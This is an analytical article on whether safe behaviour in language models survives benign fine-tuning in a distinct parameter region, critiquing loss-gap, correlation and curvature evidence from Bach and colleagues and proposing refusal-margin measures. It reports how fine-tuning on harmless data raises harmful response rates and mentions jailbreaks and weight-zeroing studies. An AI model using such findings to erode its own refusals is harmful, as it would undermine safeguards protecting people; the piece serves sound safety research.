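# Is safe behaviour stored in a separate region of a language model's parameters? Evidence from per-example loss and curvature before and after fine-tuning

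## Background: the hypothesis and four meanings of "region"

To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The developer then trains the resulting language model, usually called a base model, on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers, until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with a robbery. Training a model to refuse such requests is called safety training. Users who download the model often train it again on data for their own task. This step, called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

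Researchers disagree about what happens to safe behaviour during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might overwrite the mechanism that produced refusals, or it might leave that mechanism in place and only stop it from determining the answer. A developer could hope to reactivate a surviving mechanism with a small adjustment, but would need to rebuild one that was lost. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that safe behaviour survives in a separate region, which fine-tuning hardly changes. Their evidence comes from the loss, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and from the curvature of that loss. Whether this evidence supports the claim depends a good deal on what "region" means.

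### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Llama-3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. The full list, θ, is a single point in parameter space, which has one axis for each parameter. Training moves this point, so a chat model before fine-tuning (the original model) and after it (the fine-tuned model) are two points in the same space. Subtracting the first from the second gives the displacement, Δ.

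Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Bach and colleagues mostly use a less resource-intensive method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices (described in Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). In the fine-tuned model, a matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The number r is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

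### How much refusal a harmless dataset removes

The usual measure of safety is the harmful response rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts for which a judge rates the model's answer unsafe. Some papers call it the attack success rate.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with human-written answers. They used LoRA at rank 32 on two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. They trained each model for one pass through the data in batches of 128, or fewer than 120 updates. They then gave the models 382 harmful requests from AdvBench. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled the answers, and people reviewed the labels. The harmful response rate rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1 8B, from zero to 24.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from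 zero to 21.4% for Llama-2 7B. Full fine-tuning led to higher rates, 42.0% for Llama-3.1 8B and 52.0% for Llama-2 7B.

Other groups have found the same effect, though it varies a lot. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and found weakened refusal in 84, defined as a rise of at least ten percentage points in compliance with harmful requests. Training on Dolly weakened refusal in 18 of the 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while training on school arithmetic problems weakened it in only one model. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, initially refused to say how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, but still refused after the same amount of training on arithmetic. *When Safety Routing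 Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case, with harmful response rates of up to 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples.

The damage also depends on the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on Dolly and reduced the harmful response rate from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting settings such as batch size and learning rate. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, which is a cruder test than a trained judge. So the rise that Bach and colleagues set out to explain is specific to one training recipe as well as one dataset.

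Judges also make mistakes, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard marks many incoherent answers as unsafe. The clearest cases were models trained on multiple-choice questions that then answered safety prompts with a single letter. Bach and colleagues had people check the judge, and models trained on Dolly learn to answer in ordinary prose, so this error probably accounts for little of the rise in their figures.

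### Loss, gradient and curvature

To compute the loss on a text, a researcher runs the text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The per-example loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L(x; θ) = −(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the text and m is the number of tokens the researcher scores, which may be all of them or only those in the answer. This loss is called cross-entropy. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token, and a loss of 8 to about one in 3,000. Bach and colleagues write the formula as a sum, without dividing by m, but the values they publish look like averages. Fine-tuning is a long series of small changes to θ, each intended to lower this loss on the new data.

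The loss depends on the text and the weights. For a fixed text, the loss as a function of the weights forms a surface over parameter space, called the loss landscape. Each text has its own landscape, and a set of texts has one given by the average loss. The architecture and the text completely determine this surface, so fine-tuning moves the model to a different point on it but cannot change its shape. When Bach and colleagues write that fine-tuning "preserves" the landscape for harmful content, they have compared the shape of the same surface around two different points, the model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

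Two objects describe that shape near a point. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian, H, is a square table that records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves, and this is what "curvature" means in full. For eight billion weights the Hessian would have more than 10¹⁹ entries. Nobody computes it whole; researchers probe it along chosen directions or approximate it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, set out how both objects enter into the effect of a small displacement:

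L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

This is the second-order Taylor expansion. The middle term is the slope in the direction of travel times the distance. The last term grows with the square of the distance, and its size depends on the curvature in that direction, ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖².

For example, a toy model with two weights, a and b, might have the loss 2 + 50a² + 0.5b². At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero, and the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step along b raises it by 0.005, a hundredth as much. In the direction halfway between the two, the curvature is 50.5, so a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.25.

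If the model is at a = 0.3 instead, the loss rises from 2 to 6.5 and the slope along a rises from 0 to 30, but the Hessian stays the same. Two points can therefore have the same curvature even though the model does much worse at one of them.

Watts and colleagues use the expansion to study forgetting. Long pretraining leaves the model near a minimum of the pretraining loss, so the slope term is small there and the curvature term accounts for most of the change in loss. They warn that the formula holds only for displacements small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate. Safety training gives no reason to expect a chat model to be at a minimum of the loss on harmful texts, so the slope term may well be large for those texts. Curvature can still matter a great deal. In experiments on the small model Pythia-70M, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that the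 curvature term can erase fine-tuned behaviour even where the gradients for old and new data do not conflict.

### The hypothesis and its premises

Bach and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 22 November 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in April 2026. The preprint compared losses before and after fine-tuning for six models. The journal version kept three of them and added full fine-tuning, along with datasets of code, medical questions and reading comprehension.

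The central statement is nearly the same in both: "safety behaviors exist in a functionally distinct region of the loss landscape", and task-specific fine-tuning leaves that region "largely undisturbed". The journal version adds that this holds for LoRA and full fine-tuning alike. (Bach and colleagues call the original chat model "base", a word that usually means a model with no safety training.)

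The abstract words this differently, describing safety behaviours as "not erased but shifted to less influential regions of the parameter space". Moving a behaviour to another region is different from leaving a region undisturbed. The loss landscape is also different from parameter space, since it is a surface over that space and varies from text to text. One can reconcile the two statements, perhaps by supposing that the machinery stays in place while its influence on the answer shrinks, but the paper does not make this explicit.

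Laid out as an argument, the case has three premises:

1. Harmful texts have losses unlike those of benign texts, both before and after fine-tuning.
2. Among harmful texts, the losses keep their order: those that the original model finds most improbable are also those that the fine-tuned model finds most improbable. Losses on benign texts keep their order much less reliably.
3. The loss surface for harmful texts curves in much the same way around the original model and around the fine-tuned one.

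Bach and colleagues infer from these that the mechanism for safe behaviour is separate from the mechanism for ordinary tasks and is intact. They then build a method that restores refusals by slightly changing the weights, and treat its success as further support.

The inference assumes, without support from its premises, that the loss on a harmful text reflects the working of the refusal machinery. Loss measures how probable a given text is under the model, whereas a refusal is text the model generates in response to a request. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 8B gave unsafe answers about eighteen times as often, but the order of its losses on harmful texts hardly changed. Bach and colleagues interpret the stable losses as a sign that the machinery survived but no longer controls the answer. The loss figures alone cannot rule out an equally possible explanation, that the losses never depended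 much on that machinery and would have stayed stable whether or not it survived.

### Four things that "region" can mean

Papers on this subject use "region", "subspace" and "basin" fairly loosely. The words refer to four separate ideas, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Meaning | What the region consists of | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Example group | Texts with similar losses at one fixed setting of the weights | Losses on harmful texts cluster apart from losses on other texts |
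| Weight set | Particular weights out of the billions | Zeroing or restoring those weights changes refusal and little else |
| Subspace | Directions of change, each of which may mix many weights | Steps along those directions change refusal; equal steps in other directions do not |
| Basin | Whole settings of the weights around a safe model | The harmful response rate stays low out to some distance and then climbs |

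An example group is a region only in a loose sense, because its members are texts and have no position in parameter space. Examples can form a distinct group even when no part of the network is dedicated to handling them. In a base model with no safety training, for instance, strings of random letters all have very high losses, which separate them from English prose. Conversely, a model's refusals might depend on a small set of weights even though harmful requests, being fluent English, have ordinary losses.

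If a region is a set of weights, the natural way to test for it is to remove those weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that help a model produce harmful answers, not the weights behind refusal. They set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights to zero, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-weight model. Harmful answers fell sharply, even when the researchers used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals), and the model kept most of its other abilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that these weights are necessary for the behaviour but are not the whole mechanism, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

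A subspace need not single out any weights. For example, a model with two weights, both 0.8, might refuse whenever their sum exceeds 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, while lowering both together soon ends the refusals. There is one sensitive direction, but neither weight is "the safety weight", and setting either of them to zero breaks refusal. If the sum included eight billion weights, there would still be one sensitive direction, and a search for safety weights would return all of them.

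Papers that treat the region as a subspace define that subspace in different ways. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of log-probability gradients, which measures how strongly a model's outputs react to changing the weights in each direction. Its "alignment sensitivity subspace" for a skill consists of the few directions with the strongest reaction, measured on prompts that exercise that skill. SafeLoRA, a method for protecting safety during fine-tuning, instead uses the direction in which safety training moved the weights, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues explain is the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned one. In the two-weight example, if safety training had raised only the second weight, from 0.1 to 0.8, the SafeLoRA direction would run along the second axis,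 while the sensitive direction would run along the diagonal.

A "safety basin" is a smooth neighbourhood in parameter space within which a model stays safe. Kim and colleagues suggest that large, noisy training steps may push a model out of it. A basin can exist without any special subspace. If a model refused harmful requests at every parameter setting within a certain distance of its own and at none beyond, every direction would be equally dangerous. Real basins seem to be lopsided, but researchers describe the lopsidedness in nearly opposite ways. According to *AsFT*, moving the weights along the line from an unaligned to an aligned model keeps the model safe, and moving them at right angles to that line quickly makes it unsafe. Springer and colleagues instead locate the danger in a few directions and consider nearly all the others harmless. The two descriptions are compatible if the few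 dangerous directions are among the many at right angles to the *AsFT* line, though neither result implies the other.

If "region" means a basin, the region can be "undisturbed" even when fine-tuning makes the model unsafe. A set of test prompts and a threshold, such as a harmful response rate below 5%, determine which weight settings count as safe. Training changes the model's weights but not which settings are in that safe set. By this standard, fine-tuning on Dolly left the region unchanged but moved all three of Bach and colleagues' models outside it.

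Researchers also look for safety in activation space, which is easy to confuse with parameter space. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. Cao and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of original models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 models, including those that complied with most harmful requests. This is good evidence that the models still represent harmfulness in some form. It does not show which weights or directions are responsible, or that the models use the information when they answer. Conversely, Guo and colleagues note that curvature in parameter space shows where fine-tuning moves a model, but not yet what the model computes when it processes a harmful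 prompt.

The premises of the hypothesis mostly concern a different meaning of "region" from its conclusion. The loss gap (the difference between mean losses on harmful and benign texts) and the order of the losses both come from comparing texts at two fixed settings of the weights, so they bear directly on the example group. The curvature comparison does move the weights, but only along two directions out of billions, and it tracks the loss on harmful texts rather than the rate of refusal. The conclusion, that safety machinery is separate and intact, concerns a weight set or a subspace. To test it, one would remove the candidate weights, or step along the candidate directions, and count refusals. Bach and colleagues do neither in their loss and curvature measurements. Their restoration method does change weights and count unsafe answers, so it is a different kind of evidence, with its own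 difficulties.

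## Higher loss on harmful examples: what the gap measures

Bach and colleagues' first premise is that harmful texts have different losses from benign texts. To support this, they computed the mean loss of three chat models, before and after fine-tuning, on each of three datasets: HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and 200 test examples each from Dolly and Alpaca. The last two columns below show the loss gap, which is the harmful mean minus the benign mean.

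| Model | Harmful | Dolly | Alpaca | Gap to Dolly | Gap to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.54 → 8.09 | 1.95 → 1.24 | 1.82 → 1.08 | 6.59 → 6.85 | 6.72 → 7.01 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.35 → 10.10 | 3.07 → 1.14 | 3.36 → 0.98 | 8.28 → 8.96 | 7.99 → 9.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.11 → 11.96 | 3.75 → 1.24 | 3.49 → 1.00 | 9.36 → 10.72 | 9.62 → 10.96 |

Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. For the original Llama-3.1 8B, perplexity is about 5,100 on the harmful examples and 7 on Dolly. After fine-tuning, they fall to about 3,300 and 3.5.

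The gap is large in every case, and it widens after fine-tuning in all six comparisons. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on all three sets, by 36% to 71% on the benign examples but only 5% to 11% on the harmful ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since training on Dolly directly lowers the loss on similar texts. Showing whether harmful texts are special in this respect would require the mean loss on equally improbable harmless texts, but Bach and colleagues give means only for these three sets.

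Bach and colleagues' caption to these figures describes fine-tuning as "reducing the loss gap on harmful content". That is wrong whether "gap" means the difference between harmful and benign losses or their ratio. They may mean that the harmful loss itself fell, for example from 8.54 to 8.09. A sentence in the preprint supports this reading by connecting the decrease to an unintended "forgetting" of safety behaviours. They dropped that sentence from the journal version but kept the caption.

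If this reading is right, the same numbers are taken as evidence both that safety was lost, because the harmful loss fell, and that safety was preserved, because it stayed high. The size of the fall also does not match the damage. Llama-2 had the largest fall in harmful loss (1.25) and the smallest rise in harmful response rate (21.4 percentage points), though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

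### Which tokens the loss covers

A loss of 8.54 is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it was computed on. A harmful example could be a request alone, a request followed by a harmful answer, or a request followed by a refusal. High loss on a harmful answer could reflect a tendency not to comply. High loss on a refusal would mean that the model assigns a low probability to refusing, which is nearly the opposite. High loss on the request would show only that the wording is unusual, because the user writes that part.

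Bach and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they measure loss on harmful prompts or harmful responses. Their formula for the loss covers every token of an "input sequence". They describe HEx-PHI as a set of prompts, and it contains no responses, but elsewhere they explain that a higher loss means a lower probability of "harmful responses". For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had to generate harmful answers to the same 330 instructions with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bach and colleagues describe no such step, and neither version of their paper links to code that would show which text they used.

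Even the benign losses seem to depend on choices that the paper doesn't report. Bach and colleagues give the original Llama-2 a mean loss of 2.5 on the Dolly test set in their main results table, compared with 3.07 in the figures above. The two values for the fine-tuned model agree, at 1.1 and 1.14. A different sample or prompt format could explain the mismatch.

### How a loss of 8 or more could arise

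These losses are extremely high for English text. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The original Llama-2 chat model had a higher loss, 11.35. Qwen 2.5 has about 152,000 tokens, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of 11.9, and its losses on harmful examples were 13.11 before fine-tuning and 11.96 after. A model can only do worse than uniform guessing if it concentrates its probability on the wrong tokens at many of the scored positions.

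Refusal training creates confident predictions of this kind, but mostly at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of Llama and Gemma chat models with those of their base versions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. The Llama-2 chat model's loss on harmful answers was also much higher at those first positions.

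Over a long answer, a few improbable tokens hardly affect the mean loss. If the first five tokens of a 300-token answer have a loss of 15 each and the rest have a loss of 1, the mean is about 1.2. For the mean to reach 8.54, each of the first five would need a loss of about 453, a probability of about one in 10¹⁹⁷. Refusal training alone is therefore unlikely to explain a mean of 8.54 if the scored texts were full-length harmful answers.

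It becomes much more plausible with very short targets. If an answer has ten scored tokens, five with a loss of 15 and five with a loss of 2, the mean is 8.5. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a real example, in which an aligned model was tested on 658 prompts. Its mean loss over a fixed refusal of about seven tokens was 3.5, but its loss on the first token, "I", was 11.6.

Short targets could also produce a high loss, even without refusal training. If a program computes the loss on the answer to each HEx-PHI instruction but the data contains no answer, it may score only the special token that ends the answer. A chat model would assign a low probability to an empty answer whether or not the request was harmful. Deleting the answers from some Dolly examples and scoring them the same way would test this.

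An unfamiliar format is another possible explanation for the gap. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, and they assign lower probabilities to text that lacks them. Format probably accounts for some of the benign figures. Fine-tuning on Dolly lowered Llama-2's loss by 1.93 on Dolly but by 2.38 on Alpaca, a dataset it was not trained on. Much of what the model learned must have been common to both datasets, such as the template or a plain style of answering. If the harmful examples used a different template from the benign ones, part of the gap would come from the template. Putting all three datasets into the same template would test this.

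The cause could also be a masking mistake. A program that processes several texts at once adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length, and a mask normally excludes the padding from the average loss. If the mask fails, the average includes the padding. The error is largest for short texts because they get the most padding, and instructions without answers would probably be the shortest in the comparison. Scoring the texts one at a time, with no padding, would remove the error.

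The most direct way to test whether refusal training caused the gap would be to score the same texts with the base version of each model. If safety training is the main cause, the gap should be much smaller in the base models. A plot of the loss at each token position would also help, since refusal training should raise the loss at the start of the answer and a padding error should raise it at the padding. Bach and colleagues report neither, so the gap could still have several causes unrelated to safety.

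### Why a loss value is not a location

Even if the gap came entirely from refusal training, it would not establish Bach and colleagues' claim that harmful content "lies in a distinct and preserved region of the loss landscape". They computed both losses, 8.54 and 1.95, at the same point in parameter space, and the two numbers contain no information about which weights produced them.

A model with a single parameter can have a large loss gap that grows with training, even though it is too small to contain two mechanisms. Suppose the parameter is the probability that a coin lands heads, and its value is 0.9. The loss is 0.11 on heads and 2.30 on tails, a gap of about 2.2. If further training on heads raises the parameter to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05 on heads and rises to 3.00 on tails, which widens the gap to about 2.9.

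### Whether the loss tracks refusals

One of Bach and colleagues' experiments suggests that high loss on harmful examples need not go along with safe behaviour, which would make the gap less useful. They tried to make the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B safe again using several methods, all of which raise the loss on a "forget set" of harmful examples. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises this loss. GradDiff also lowers the loss on ordinary examples, with a number α setting the balance. Bach and colleagues' own method takes curvature into account when choosing each step. ARC-Challenge, in the last column, is a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

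| Model | Forget loss | Harmful response rate | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before any repair | 8.8 | 25.5% | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.9 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| GradDiff, α = 0.5 | 44.0 | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| GradDiff, α = 1.0 | 19.0 | 27.0% | 18.8% |
| GradDiff, α = 2.0 | 17.9 | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Bach and colleagues' method | 15.5 | 3.0% | 53.3% |

Gradient ascent almost tripled the loss but reduced unsafe answers by only one percentage point, or about four of the 382 test prompts. GradDiff with α = 0.5 produced the highest loss, but the model still answered unsafely 22% of the time. The safest model had the smallest increase in loss. Across the six rows, the correlation between loss and harmful response rate is about 0.1. If loss were a good measure of safety, the correlation would be strongly negative. The original model's mean loss on the full harmful set was 8.54,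 barely above the fine-tuned model's 8.09, but its harmful response rate was 1.4%.

Bach and colleagues similarly conclude that raising the loss does not guarantee refusals, because the model may produce incoherent text instead. The low ARC-Challenge scores suggest that three of the models were badly damaged. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard tends to label incoherent answers as unsafe, so some of the "harmful" responses may have been nonsense. GradDiff with α = 2.0 is a fairer comparison because it kept most of the model's ability. Its loss (17.9) was close to that of Bach and colleagues' method (15.5), but it gave unsafe answers about eight times as often.

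The comparison also calls for caution because the losses come from HEx-PHI and the harmful response rates from AdvBench. A method could therefore raise the loss on the texts it trained on without changing how the model handles new requests. Some of the table's entries also look misplaced. For example, the ability scores for the fine-tuned model match those that Bach and colleagues report elsewhere for the model after repair. The scores for their own method match a different experiment, in which they repaired a fully fine-tuned model and the harmful response rate was 10.5% rather than 3.0%. These apparent errors mostly affect the ability scores, but the whole table needs checking against the original runs.

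Loss can be a poor guide to behaviour because, as Wang and Veitch (2025) point out in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, the probabilities a model gives to fixed responses do not directly correspond to what it generates. A model may rate a truthful answer above a false one and still produce neither, if both are improbable. Their point is about truthfulness, but it applies even more strongly here. A 100-token text has a probability of e⁻⁸⁵⁴ at a mean loss of 8.54 and e⁻⁸⁰⁹ at a mean loss of 8.09, so the model will never write it in either case. When fine-tuning makes the model comply, it writes some other harmful answer, whose probability nobody measured.

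### The refusal margin

A better measure would compare the two things the model might actually do. For a harmful request x, one can take the log-probability that the answer opens with a refusal and subtract the log-probability that it opens with compliance:

M(x; θ) = log p(refusal opening | x) − log p(compliant opening | x)

Suppose the original model starts with "I" (as in "I cannot") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. The margin is ln(90/1), or about 4.5. If fine-tuning changes these to 20% and 50%, the margin falls to about −0.9, and the negative sign means the model is now more likely to start with "Sure" than with "I". Unlike the mean loss, the margin does not depend on the length of a target text, and unusual wording in the request affects it only if that wording favours one opening over the other.

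In many chat models, the opening of an answer strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama-2 7B chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of HEx-PHI instructions. When they forced the base version to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning (2026)* reports that excluding the first five tokens of every answer from the training loss left the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did.

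*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) already uses a margin of this kind to filter fine-tuning data. It subtracts the model's raw score for "Sure" from its raw score for "I" at the first position of the answer. (Log-probabilities would give the same difference, because they subtract the same term from both raw scores.) It estimates how much training on each example would lower this margin, and removes those that would lower it most before fine-tuning. In one test, Llama-3.1 8B was trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and filtering reduced the harmful response rate from 98% to 1%. The margin evidently carries information about safety that a filter can use, at least when the threat is plainly harmful data.

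*Safety Offset Learning* notes that "I" can begin a helpful answer as well as a refusal, so longer openings such as "I cannot" are more reliable signs of refusal. Many answers in Dolly go straight to the content, so a model fine-tuned on it might open with a refusal 0.2% of the time and with "Sure" 0.1% of the time. Its margin would be positive, at 0.7, even though it almost never refuses. This is Wang and Veitch's problem again, because the margin compares two improbable texts. Comparing refusal with every other opening avoids the problem and gives log-odds of ln(0.002/0.998) = −6.2.

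The first token can mislead even when the openings are well chosen. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the probability of opening with a refusal was at least 0.9, but in 22 cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Harmful training data may cause this more often than Dolly does, but anyone judging by the first-token margin alone would have counted those 22 answers as safe.

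One remedy is to follow the margin over several tokens. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) track the margin between a list of compliant words and a list of refusing words at each token of the answer. The average margin over the first five tokens predicted fairly well whether a jailbreak would succeed. They studied attacks on unchanged models, not fine-tuning, and they warn that the raw values are not comparable between models. A before-and-after comparison would therefore need calibration, for instance against each model's margins on harmless requests.

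For Bach and colleagues' three models, one could compute the log-odds of refusal on each AdvBench request before and after fine-tuning, and compare them with the judged answers to the same requests. Per-request results would be more informative than the mean because safety loss can be uneven. Chen, Han and colleagues found in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* that some groups of safety-training examples are consistently easier to forget than others under harmful fine-tuning. A similar fall in log-odds on every request would fit a refusal mechanism that still works but has less influence on the answer. A sharp fall on only some kinds of request would suggest that fine-tuning had damaged particular parts of what the model learned.

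## Do losses keep their order after fine-tuning?

The second premise of the hypothesis concerns individual texts, not averages. Bach and colleagues computed the loss of each text under the original model and again under the fine-tuned model. They then measured how closely the two lists agreed, using the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (L₀(x) − M₀)(L₁(x) − M₁) / √[ Σ (L₀(x) − M₀)² × Σ (L₁(x) − M₁)² ]

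L₀(x) and L₁(x) are the losses on text x before and after fine-tuning, M₀ and M₁ are their means over the dataset, and each sum runs over all texts in the dataset. In a plot of the new losses against the old ones, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

Adding a constant to every loss, or multiplying every loss by the same positive number, leaves r unchanged. If fine-tuning halved the loss on every harmful text, r would be 1. The loss correlation can therefore be high even if the losses change a lot, as long as plotting the new losses against the old ones gives roughly a rising straight line.

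Bach and colleagues call r a correlation between the two models' "responses" to harmful content, but the losses are measured on fixed texts, so neither model generates a response in this test.

### The reported correlations

The journal version covers six datasets, including HEx-PHI (the harmful set), CodeAlpaca (programming instructions), MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and SQuAD v2 (questions about short passages).

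| Dataset | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | Llama-2 7B, full | Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1 8B, full | Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | Qwen 2.5 7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.941 |
| Dolly | 0.056 | −0.004 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.014 | 0.526 |
| Alpaca | −0.055 | 0.185 | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.067 | 0.129 |
| CodeAlpaca | 0.551 | 0.396 | 0.780 | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.363 |
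| MedMCQA | −0.465 | 0.597 | 0.554 | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.012 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.596 | 0.649 | 0.516 | 0.366 | 0.515 | 0.312 |

The harmful set has the highest correlation in every column, usually by a wide margin. Sampling error cannot explain this. The 95% interval around the lowest harmful correlation, 0.852, runs from about 0.82 to 0.88 with 330 texts. The interval around the highest Dolly correlation, 0.550, runs from about 0.45 to 0.64 with 200 texts.

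The correlations for harmful examples differ more than they appear to, because r compresses differences near 1. Its square is the share of the variation in the new losses that a linear fit to the old losses explains. For Llama-2, this share is 98% after LoRA and 73% after full fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues consider the lower share natural, since full fine-tuning can change every weight.

The preprint also included three models that the journal version leaves out. Bach and colleagues found clearly lower correlations on harmful texts for two of them, 0.771 for Mistral 7B and 0.799 for Gemma 2, which correspond to about 60% of the variation. The third, Llama-2 13B, had a correlation of 0.994, so the omission did not remove only the weak results. The restoration experiments in both versions use only the three remaining models, which may be why the journal version leaves out the others. The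 harmful correlations in the journal table are all at least 0.99 under LoRA, but two of the six models in the preprint fell below 0.8. Even those two had much lower correlations on Dolly and Alpaca than on harmful texts, between 0.087 and 0.291.

### Unfamiliar data as an explanation

Fine-tuning on Dolly might disturb only the losses on similar texts, so harmful texts might keep their order because they are unlike the training data rather than because of safety. Bach and colleagues added CodeAlpaca, MedMCQA and SQuAD v2 to the journal version to address this possibility. They argue that if unfamiliarity were the cause, all dissimilar data would show similarly high correlations. Correlations for the new datasets range from −0.465 to 0.862, so they conclude that safety behaviours occupy "a functionally distinct region".

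The argument counts only against the simplest version of the alternative, in which every text outside the training distribution keeps its loss. Unfamiliarity could still be one influence among several. The table contains some evidence for this, since texts further from the training data seem to keep their order better, though with many exceptions. Under LoRA, the correlations average 0.51 on the three added datasets and 0.19 on Dolly and Alpaca. Under full fine-tuning, the averages are 0.44 and 0.31.

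Dolly is a poor point of comparison because it is the training distribution. Training lowers high losses more than low ones, since they have further to fall. Two Dolly answers with losses of 5 and 2 might both end up near 1.2 once the model has learned the dataset's style. Most of the original difference would then be gone, and random variation in training would determine the new order. We would therefore expect successful training to leave a correlation near zero between losses before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca probably behaves the same way because it also consists of general instructions with plain answers.

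The other three datasets are not matched to the harmful set either. MedMCQA has multiple-choice answers and SQuAD v2 has a passage before each question, while HEx-PHI consists of bare instructions without answers. CodeAlpaca is fairly close to Dolly, and Cao and colleagues group both with Alpaca as "instruction-style" data, in contrast to arithmetic and medical questions. Bach and colleagues report no mean loss for their added datasets, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar each one was to the models.

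The MedMCQA results also cast doubt on reading r as a measure of whether a region of the network survived. For Llama-2, the correlation is −0.465 under LoRA and 0.597 under full fine-tuning. For Qwen, it is 0.862 under LoRA and 0.012 under full fine-tuning. On that reading, medical knowledge would have to survive LoRA but not full fine-tuning in Qwen, and show roughly the reverse in Llama-2. The losses seem more likely to depend on something incidental, such as how each fine-tuned model tends to begin a multiple-choice answer. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of the variation is noise.

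### The effect of spread

Even if fine-tuning disturbed every dataset equally, the correlations could differ a great deal. Suppose the new loss is the old loss plus a constant and some random noise that is independent of the old loss:

L₁(x) = L₀(x) + c + ε(x)

Let s be the standard deviation of the old losses (their spread) and n the standard deviation of the noise. The covariance of the old and new losses is s², and the new losses have a standard deviation of √(s² + n²). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

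r = s² / (s × √(s² + n²)) = s / √(s² + n²)

The correlation depends only on the ratio of noise to spread, not on the constant c. With noise of 0.4, a dataset whose losses have a spread of 4 gives a correlation of 0.995, while one with a spread of 0.3 gives 0.6. Fine-tuning has disturbed the individual losses by the same amount in both cases, but the first correlation is close to that of Bach and colleagues' harmful texts and the second is close to those of several of their controls.

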